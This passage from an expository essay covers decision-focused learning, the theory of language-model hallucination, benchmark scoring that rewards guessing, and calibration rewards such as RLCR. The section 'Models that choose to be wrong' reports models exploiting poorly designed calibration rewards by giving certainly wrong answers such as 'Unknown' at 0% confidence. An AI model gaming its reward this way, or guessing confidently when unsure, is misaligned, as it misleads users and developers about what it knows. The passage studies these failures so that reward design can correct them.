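| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
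| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment had the lower weighted loss every time, even though the other models had trained on that loss. In every case but infiltration, the worst of its five runs beat the best run of weighted training. The final classifications improved much less. Utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, but stayed the same to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration. The 27% reduction in loss on CIFAR-10 raised utility by only 0.1%, because the models already classified almost every picture correctly.

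The costs still had to be included, either in training or in the decision afterwards. Models trained without weights did much worse than the weighted ones on the weighted loss when nobody adjusted their outputs. Earlier studies of yes-or-no problems had found little difference between including costs in training and including them afterwards. According to Autor and colleagues, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including costs in the decision at all matters more.

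Part of the result may have a simpler explanation than incentives, which is that weighting gives the accidental features of a few images more influence on the model. Only about 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, but with 99-to-1 weights they carry nearly a quarter of the total weight. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from regression theory, where unweighted estimates are more precise if the noise is equal everywhere. They object that unweighted training would then have done better even without adjustment, which did not happen. But unadjusted outputs estimate a different quantity from the one the weighted loss rewards, so their poor scores do not show how well the models had learned the risks.

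### Training on the decision itself

*Decision-focused learning* instead scores a model by the quality of the decisions its forecasts lead to, regardless of how accurate the forecasts are.

Suppose two routes to work take 30 and 32 minutes. Squared error is the usual loss for forecasts of quantities. A model that forecasts 31.5 and 31 minutes has an average squared error of about 1.6, but a driver who follows it takes the slower route and spends 2 extra minutes, which is the model's regret. A model that forecasts 40 and 42 minutes is off by ten minutes on each route, so its average squared error is 100, but its regret is zero because it ranks the routes correctly.

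In general, let $c$ be the list of actual costs, $\hat c$ the forecasts, and $z(\hat c)$ the option that would be cheapest if the forecasts were right. The decision loss is

$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c\cdot z(\hat c)-c\cdot z(c),$$

which is the actual cost of the chosen option minus the cost of the best one. In practice, the option may be a delivery schedule for a whole city. At each training step, the model makes its forecasts, an optimization program finds the plan that looks cheapest, and the training program calculates what that plan would really have cost.

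Neural networks are hard to train on this loss because they learn by small adjustments in whichever direction lowers the loss, and most small adjustments don't change it. If the forecast for the faster route falls from 31.5 to 31.4, the driver still takes the slower one, and the loss stays at 2. It drops to zero only when the forecast for the faster route falls below the forecast for the slower one. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that for problems with linear costs, the slope of the decision loss is zero almost everywhere.

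Developers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a substitute that changes smoothly enough to guide learning. The best-known is SPO+, short for "smart predict-then-optimize plus", which Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas introduced. If the forecasts for the two routes are $a$ and $b$, it equals

$$\max(0,\;2+2(a-b)).$$

For forecasts of 31.5 and 31, SPO+ is 3. It falls steadily as the first forecast drops or the second rises, and is zero once the first is at least a minute below the second. SPO+ is never less than the regret, so reducing it also limits the regret. Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning*, trace SPO+ to a loss developed two decades earlier for support vector machines, a type of classifier.

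Other methods add random noise to the forecasts and average the regret over it, which turns the sudden drop into a slope. *PolyStepOR* (2026) describes a method that shifts the model's settings by larger steps and solves the problem again after each one, so that a step can cross the point where the decision changes. Solving the problem so often takes a lot of computation. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) proposes solving it less often by using *dual variables*, which measure how much each constraint, such as a limit on trucks, adds to the cost.

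### Measured gains

The largest practical test comes from Sierra Leone, where a government agency distributes free medicines to clinics every quarter. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts each clinic's demand and divides the stock to minimize unmet demand. Its training loss gives extra weight to clinics likely to run short, because an error about a clinic with plenty of stock seldom matters.

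In 2023, the government used the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, following a randomized schedule. Clinics record the medicines they hand out but not the patients they turn away, so the team measured consumption. It was 19% higher in those districts than the team estimates it would have been without the system, and the government then extended it nationwide. However, the comparison was with a spreadsheet that pharmacists often corrected by hand. The new system also pooled data across clinics, used census and satellite data where records were poor, and optimized the allocation. The 19% reflects all these changes together, and the trial did not measure how much the training loss contributed.

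Laboratory comparisons isolate the training method better, but they mostly use artificial problems. Signorelli and Lombardi (2025), in *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via On-line Trainable Surrogates*, compared several decision-focused methods with a model trained for likelihood, on problems such as choosing which items to pack when their weights or values are uncertain. SPO+ had by far the lowest regret where its assumptions held, but one of the newer methods often did worse than likelihood training. Computing time also affected the results. On a large problem with a 15-minute limit, a method that repeatedly called the optimization program ran out of time with an average regret of 3.54. Signorelli and Lombardi's own method, which replaces most of those calls with a learned approximation, finished with an average regret of 1.51.

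### What reaches the decision-maker

Part of the case for decision-focused learning is an argument against forecasting only a single number. Schiffer and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that plans its routes from forecasts of demand. If a forecast is 5% too high, a truck leaves with some empty space, but if it is 5% too low, the company may have to send a second truck. Squared error penalizes the two mistakes equally. But a planner who had the probability of every level of demand could work out how much spare space to carry, and the training loss would not have to include the price of a second truck.

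Liu shows that if the total cost is a sum of uncertain amounts, such as the travel times for each stretch of a driver's route, the best plan depends only on the average of each amount. Signorelli and Lombardi note that decision-focused learning then loses its advantage if the model estimates those averages well.

In other cases, the right number depends on the costs. Suppose a clinic buys a medicine each week for $1 a dose, unused doses spoil, and every request it cannot meet does $4 of harm. It should keep adding doses until the chance of needing the next one falls to 1 in 4, which means ordering enough to meet demand in 75% of weeks. If an unmet request does $20 of harm, the figure rises to 95%. A forecaster who sends the clinic only the right number must therefore know the harm, as Rudner would expect, but could instead send the whole distribution of demand and let the clinic account for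 the harm itself, as Jeffrey wanted.

Sending the whole distribution is not always practical. A delivery company with hundreds of customers would need the probability of every combination of their demands, and Schiffer and colleagues point out that estimating this can take exponentially large datasets. Finding the best plan for such a distribution may also take too long. Developers can instead train a model to output whatever numbers lead an ordinary optimization program to a good plan, even if those numbers no longer describe the customers' demand. The case for including costs in training is strong here because the realistic alternative is a single forecast that ignores them.

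### When the model cannot fit the truth

The choice also depends on how accurately the model can represent demand. Suppose the clinic needs 10 doses in nine weeks out of ten and 100 doses in the tenth, when there is an outbreak. Its forecasting model uses a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts that is determined by its average alone and cannot represent rare outbreaks. Maximum likelihood training sets that average to 19, the true average. If each unmet request costs $4, the clinic then orders 22 doses, at an average weekly cost of $53.20 including the harm from unmet requests. The best order is 10 doses, which costs $46.00 on average. Decision-focused training would find this order by choosing a Poisson distribution with an average of, say, 8.5, even though that distribution describes demand poorly.

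In this example, more data would not help likelihood training. Write $q_\theta$ for a model with settings $\theta$, $x_i$ for the observations, $z_\theta$ for the best decision if the model were right, and $C$ for the cost. The two approaches choose

$$\hat\theta_{\text{likelihood}}=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i\log q_\theta(x_i),$$

$$\hat\theta_{\text{decision}}=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i C(z_\theta,x_i).$$

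As data accumulate, likelihood training converges to the available model with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, while decision-focused training converges to the one whose decisions have the lowest expected cost. If one of the available models matches the true distribution exactly, both methods end up with the best decision, and the choice between them depends on how quickly they reach it.

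Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, show that if some setting of the model matches the truth, likelihood training is better on large samples. It is then no more likely than decision-focused training to exceed any given level of regret. This is because decisions discard information that likelihood training uses. A driver's choice between two routes shows which had the lower forecast, but not how wrong either forecast was, and likelihood training learns from both errors. If no setting matches the truth, decision-focused training does better.

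Although no real model is exactly right, decision-focused training is not always the better choice. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) find that with a finite amount of data, decision-focused training produces large regrets less often when the model is clearly wrong, but likelihood training can still do better when the model is nearly right. The X-ray results fit this pattern because a deep network is flexible enough to come close to the true risks, whereas the clinic's Poisson model is not.

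### When the costs change

Building costs into training also fits a model to those particular costs, so it can do worse when they change. Suppose the harm from an unmet request rises from $4 to $20 after the clinic has trained its forecasting model. The best order is now 100 doses, at a cost of $100. With the decision-focused model, whose average is 8.5, the clinic orders 14 doses, at a cost of $186. With the likelihood-trained model, it orders 26, at a cost of $174. The decision-focused model was the better of the two when the harm was $4, but it is now the worse. Both do badly because neither can represent outbreaks.

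A decision-focused forecast may also be useless for any other purpose. Multiplying both travel times by ten does not change which route looks faster, so forecasts of 400 and 420 minutes get the same decision loss as forecasts of 40 and 42. A driver given the inflated forecasts will take the right route but will not know when to leave home.

Jeffrey's argument is strongest when one model serves many people, or when nobody knows the costs until after training. Rudner's is strongest for a system that repeatedly makes one kind of decision with stable costs, especially if its model is too simple to describe the world well.

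Developers can also combine the two approaches. Signorelli and Lombardi started one of the decision-focused methods in their comparison from a model already trained for likelihood. Costs can guide the choice of data too, as Liu suggests. If a hospital treats patients whose risk is above 1%, extra tests on patients near that threshold are more useful than tests on patients who are almost certainly ill. The hospital can then train on the results with an ordinary loss and still obtain probabilities that other hospitals can use.

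## Predicting text, passing tests and telling the truth

When a language model's training data do not settle a question, the training objective affects whether the model guesses, declines to answer, or gives an answer and states how likely it is to be right. Suppose the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right. If people who write about the subject always state an answer, likelihood training pushes the model to give this one about 30% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise rewards giving that answer every time. A reward that also scores stated confidence can favor giving the answer and saying it is 30% likely to be right, which is what someone who has to act on it needs.

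### Why error-free text still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on error-free text will still make false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*. This needs a proof because a model could avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating its training documents word for word. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of the training text would also avoid them, but it would need an impractical amount of data.

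The proof compares writing statements with judging them. It divides all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which gives errors no probability, and let $\hat p$ be the trained model. The model's error rate, $\text{err}=\hat p(E)$, is the probability that a statement it writes is false.

Now use the same model as a judge. Half of the statements it has to judge are valid ones drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn at random from $E$. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the fraction it misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Then

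$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|.$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more wrong statements than right ones. $A$ is the set of statements the judge accepts, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes such statements and how often they occur in the training text.

Each error the judge accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The judge can also reject valid statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also writes rejected statements, valid or not, 20% of the time. It gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones total at most $|V|/|E|$,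 and the rest of the 20% must be errors.

Suppose the training text consists of statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common, and the model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 people, it has learned only that each has a birthday, so it gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The judge rejects the true birthdays of those 200 people, because the model gives each one a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The judge therefore gets 10% of the test wrong. Since $\delta$ is zero, the bound implies that at least 19.7% of the model's statements are false. The actual figure is 19.9%.

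The model could avoid every error by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned. But those people account for 80% of the training text and would account for all of the model's text, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would guarantee nothing. The model's cross-entropy loss would also be infinite, because it would give zero probability to 200 true statements that occur. Giving probability to false dates raises the loss only by leaving less probability for true statements.

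Likelihood training tends to make $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every accepted statement by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. They show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from one. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end training with a small $\delta$.

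### Facts that appear once

The facts missing from a model's training text are hard to list, but counting the facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how often missing ones will come up. If the text mentions a person's birthday only once, that mention would have been new to someone who had read everything else. The share of birthday mentions that are the only one for that person therefore estimates the chance that the next birthday to come up will be one the text has never given. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

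Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors arise mainly with people whose birthdays never appeared in the data, and the model may have memorized the birthdays that appeared once.

The exact theorem is weaker than the round number. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $\text{sr}$ the share of them that are facts seen once, and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a probability of at least 99%,

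$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

With a million examples, a 20% share and $\delta=0$, this lower bound on the error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, it rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method achieves an error rate close to $\text{sr}$ with $\delta=0$, so the bound could not be much higher on large datasets.

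The theorem still applies when the training text includes "I don't know". Imitating such text does not solve the problem, because people write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a date whether or not it has learned the right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

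### How far the argument reaches

Assuming error-free text makes the result stronger, because a model trained on real text can also copy the mistakes in it. Other assumptions limit the result to arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published, which no rule could predict. A model can get sums right even if it has never seen them, because they follow from rules. It also seldom gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in its training text.

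The bound is a minimum, and models also err for other reasons. Language models have often invented references to books and articles, although most real publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can also be too limited for its task. The *trigram* models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model makes the same prediction after "she lost it and was completely out of" as after "he lost it and was completely out of", so it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

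*Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. The first is that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods, and the second is that it produces them about as often as unseen facts come up. Both hold only up to an error term, and in one version of the theorem that term grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing. This does not show that training on more text eliminates the falsehoods.

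Models also appear to be poorly calibrated on long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared how improbable a model's own text is under that model with how improbable human text is. In a calibrated model, the two would match on average. In models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, the models' own text became steadily more improbable as it grew longer, because each odd word became part of the context for the next. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary prose. At the reported rate of improvement, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The paper's measure is not $\delta$, so this result does not refute the theorem's assumption, but it suggests that a model's long answers are not a faithful sample of the kind of text it learned from. The usual remedies are to block improbable words and to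 train the model further to follow instructions. Both make the text more coherent but worsen the model's likelihood on human text.

The theorem also doesn't show that language models must hallucinate. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make a false statement. It would have a large $\delta$ because it would write very differently from its training text.

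This is consistent with the earlier case for calibrated forecasts. A small $\delta$ means that a model writes particular statements about as often as people do. A model that declines to name an obscure person's birthday no longer writes like people who knew the date, but it can still accurately give each date a probability of 1 in 365.

### Tests that reward guessing

Training after the text-prediction stage could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests give no credit for declining. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the guess could be right, even if the guess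 is a birthday picked at random.

Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions, the OpenAI models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini answered 20.6% and 16.0% correctly. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy was 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

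In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that prominent public leaderboards used. Nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer that may contain hallucinations, so a plausible invention could still score higher than "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the scores can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on the tests. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often rewards guessing directly, because a correct answer earns one and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero.

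### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$. Answering earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which is above zero when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above some threshold $t$, set $t=L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

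$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. The same arithmetic gives the doctor's treatment threshold. A penalty of 9 suits someone for whom a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right answer is good.

Some school and university entrance exams already penalize wrong answers, and machine learning researchers have studied the choice between answering and declining since at least 1970. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests and stating the penalty in each question. If the penalty isn't stated, a model can't adjust to it, and whether a model that declines often outscores one that rarely declines will depend on the penalty. If it is stated, one model can do well under any penalty by changing how often it declines.

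They tried this in February 2026 with four leading models of the time and a simple safeguard. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, no safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, safeguard |
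|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, although it reduced their errors. When the questions stated a penalty, the safeguard improved every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the questions did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when they did. But the models were still too confident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

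These results show that models can respond to a stated penalty, but chatbot users seldom state one. The right penalty also depends on the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while inventing the weight limit of a lift could kill someone. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without saying by how much. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence on every question. A model that can only answer or decline is like Rudner's scientist, who cannot accept a hypothesis without deciding how bad a mistake would be.

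### Rewarding stated confidence

A model that states its confidence leaves that decision to the user, as Jeffrey recommended. But a developer cannot reward calibration alone. Kalai and colleagues note that a model has no calibration error if it answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two aims in a method called *RLCR*, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is

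$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

which is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being correct. Since the Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, the best confidence to state is $q=p$. The expected Brier loss is then $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$, and the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that the answer is correct.

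With the log loss in place of the Brier loss, the expected reward is $p$ minus the entropy:

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p=0.3$ this is about −0.31, while at $p=0$ it is zero. A model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right would therefore score higher by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. This happens because the log loss gives such a large penalty for surprises. If a model states a confidence of 1% and turns out to be right, it gains one point for the correct answer but loses 4.6 for the confidence. If it is wrong, it loses only 0.01.

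Damani and colleagues give a general test. Write $S(q,z)$ for the loss on the stated confidence and $\lambda$ for the points earned by a correct answer. Better answers always earn at least as much if

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every }p.$$

The left-hand side is the model's confidence loss when it is right minus its confidence loss when it is wrong. For the Brier loss, this difference is $1-2p$, which is never above 1, so one point for correctness is enough to offset it. For the log loss, it is $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough.

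### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and stated a confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone, and trained a separate model to predict when the correctness-only version would be right.

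The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. The unfamiliar tasks are six other tests on subjects including mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
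| None after text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, training for correctness made the model's confidence less reliable than before, while RLCR made it more reliable. But even with RLCR, stated confidence on these tasks differed from accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, which is still a large gap for anyone who has to rely on it. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

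The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its error was 0.09, and its answers were nearly as short as the correctness-trained model's.

Accuracy fell more in a later comparison. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on six problem sets. Its accuracy was 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with the correctness reward. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. The theory does not rule this out, because it shows which answers earn the highest reward but not how well a model of limited size learns to produce them.

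Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is wrong, the model loses points for confidence in the reasoning, and if it is right, the model loses points for any gap between that confidence and its confidence in the answer. On the Qwen model, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems to 56.5% and reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16. But with the extra penalties, the reward is no longer proper. If each had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest average reward by stating 40%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the reward pushing the model towards lower confidence, which helps an overconfident model but would harm one that is not.

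### Models that choose to be wrong

Damani and colleagues warned that some rewards would favour wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models do learn to exploit these rewards. The table gives the expected reward under three schemes for a model that states its true chance of being right.

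| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

When the penalty is twice the Brier loss, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher than an honest attempt if the attempt has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the log loss, the threshold is about 65%.

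Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters under each scheme. When they rewarded calibration alone, with either the Brier or the log loss, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. Adding a point for correctness did not always prevent this. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model trained for correctness alone got between 39% and 53% right, depending on the difficulty. The models trained with the point for correctness and either twice the Brier loss or the log loss got almost nothing right. In some runs the model ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

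On HotpotQA questions with some of the source paragraphs removed, a reward with twice the Brier loss lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The model therefore gave up a larger share of its correct answers on the hard questions. RLCR's reward, which uses a single Brier loss, kept accuracy at 63% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones.

An incentive to be wrong did not always have this effect. On the hardest problems in another mathematics dataset, BigMath, the model had about a 32% chance of success, well below the 50% break-even point, but training with twice the Brier loss left its accuracy on these problems unchanged. Tan and colleagues leave open the question of when a model learns to exploit the incentive. Removing the incentive does not guarantee good results either. Under one of their schemes that did not reward wrong answers, accuracy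 on the easier DeepMath problems fell from 53% to 33%.

Developers can still use the log loss if they limit its size. Tan and colleagues divided it by about 5.3, which removes the incentive to give wrong answers as long as the stated confidence stays above about 0.5%. They found no sign of gaming with this reward.

### A penalty for every threshold

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to tests with penalties. Imagine that a model's stated confidence $q$ decides what it does on many such tests, each with a different threshold $t$. It answers on every test with a threshold below $q$ and declines on the rest. If $w(t)$ is the weight on each threshold, its total reward is

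$$\int_0^q w(t)\,dt\quad\text{if right},\qquad -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt\quad\text{if wrong}.$$

With $w(t)=2(1-t)$, the integrals are $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which are RLCR's rewards for a correct and a wrong answer. So RLCR rewards a model as if it were taking tests with every possible penalty at once and using its stated confidence to decide which to answer.

This also explains why RLCR cannot favour wrong answers. On each test, a model can decline and score zero, and a higher chance of being right never lowers its expected score for answering. The same is true of a weighted sum of such tests, and a developer can choose the weights to suit the users, as with treatment thresholds.

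### More than one answer

RLCR still rewards a single answer, although a person may need to hear about several. Suppose a patient's symptoms suggest a 40% chance of tuberculosis, a 30% chance of pneumonia and a 30% chance of bronchitis. RLCR would train a model to answer tuberculosis with 40% confidence, and the user would learn nothing about the other two.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to list several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average Brier loss of the confidences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,000 short descriptions of patients, each of which could have several plausible diagnoses, and asked it for three diagnoses per patient. For comparison, they took three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

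The separate answers often repeated the same diagnosis, while the lists almost never did. Puri and colleagues' measure of correct diagnoses per set rose from 0.65 to 0.77, and the model used fewer than half as many words and word fragments. But the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. On programming problems, the accuracy of the first answer instead rose from 27% to 48%.

Whether the medical model improved depends on how doctors use it. A doctor who treats only the first disease on the list would do better with the single-answer model. A doctor who orders tests for every serious possibility might prefer the model that gives a list, even though a benchmark that scores only the first diagnosis would rank it lower.

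## Treating reward as a probability

A probability measures how likely an outcome is, and a utility measures how good it is. A short formula turns a utility into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. Researchers have used this formula to describe acting well as making the world match a distribution, and training on reward as a form of Bayesian inference.

### Good outcomes as short codes

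An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more common outcomes. Morse code, for example, uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If an outcome $x$ has probability $q(x)$, the ideal code uses $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits for it, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits.

John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), applied this to utilities in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Take a utility $u$, choose any positive number $\alpha$, and define

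$$q(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x e^{\alpha u(x)}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If an action $a$ leads to outcome $x$ with probability $p_a(x)$, taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_a}[-\log q(x)]=\log Z-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_a}[u(x)].$$

No action can change $Z$, so the action with the highest expected utility also leads to the world with the shortest expected description.

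Suppose a builder can end up with a pile of lumber, a half-built house or a finished house, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If $\alpha=\ln 2$, these outcomes have probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 under $q$. Their code lengths are then 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits, so each extra unit of utility shortens the code by one bit.

The formula requires $Z$ to be finite. It always is when there are finitely many outcomes, but it becomes infinite if utility is one per paperclip and the number of paperclips has no limit. When a reader raised this case, johnswentworth proposed dropping $Z$ and comparing only differences in code length, since each extra paperclip still saves the same number of bits.

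### Moving the model or moving the world

The expected code length is a cross-entropy, the same quantity that likelihood training minimizes. The two problems differ in which distribution can move:

$$\text{training:}\quad\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q_\theta(x)],$$

$$\text{acting:}\quad\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_a}[-\log q(x)].$$

Training adjusts a model to fit fixed data, whereas an agent acts to make the world fit a fixed target. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. If a street has fewer houses than a model predicts, the model should change, but if it has fewer than a builder wants, the builder should build more.

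This difference also changes the solution. In both problems the cross-entropy is an entropy plus a KL divergence, and for acting it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_a}[-\log q(x)]=H(p_a)+\mathrm{KL}(p_a\,\|\,q).$$

A model in training cannot change the entropy, but an agent can reduce it by making the world more predictable, which also shortens the description. A builder who produced the three outcomes in exactly the target's proportions would average 1.38 bits and a utility of 1.43, while one who finished every house would average 0.81 bits and a utility of 2. Maximizing utility therefore means making the target's most probable outcome happen every time, if the agent can, rather than making the world match the target distribution.

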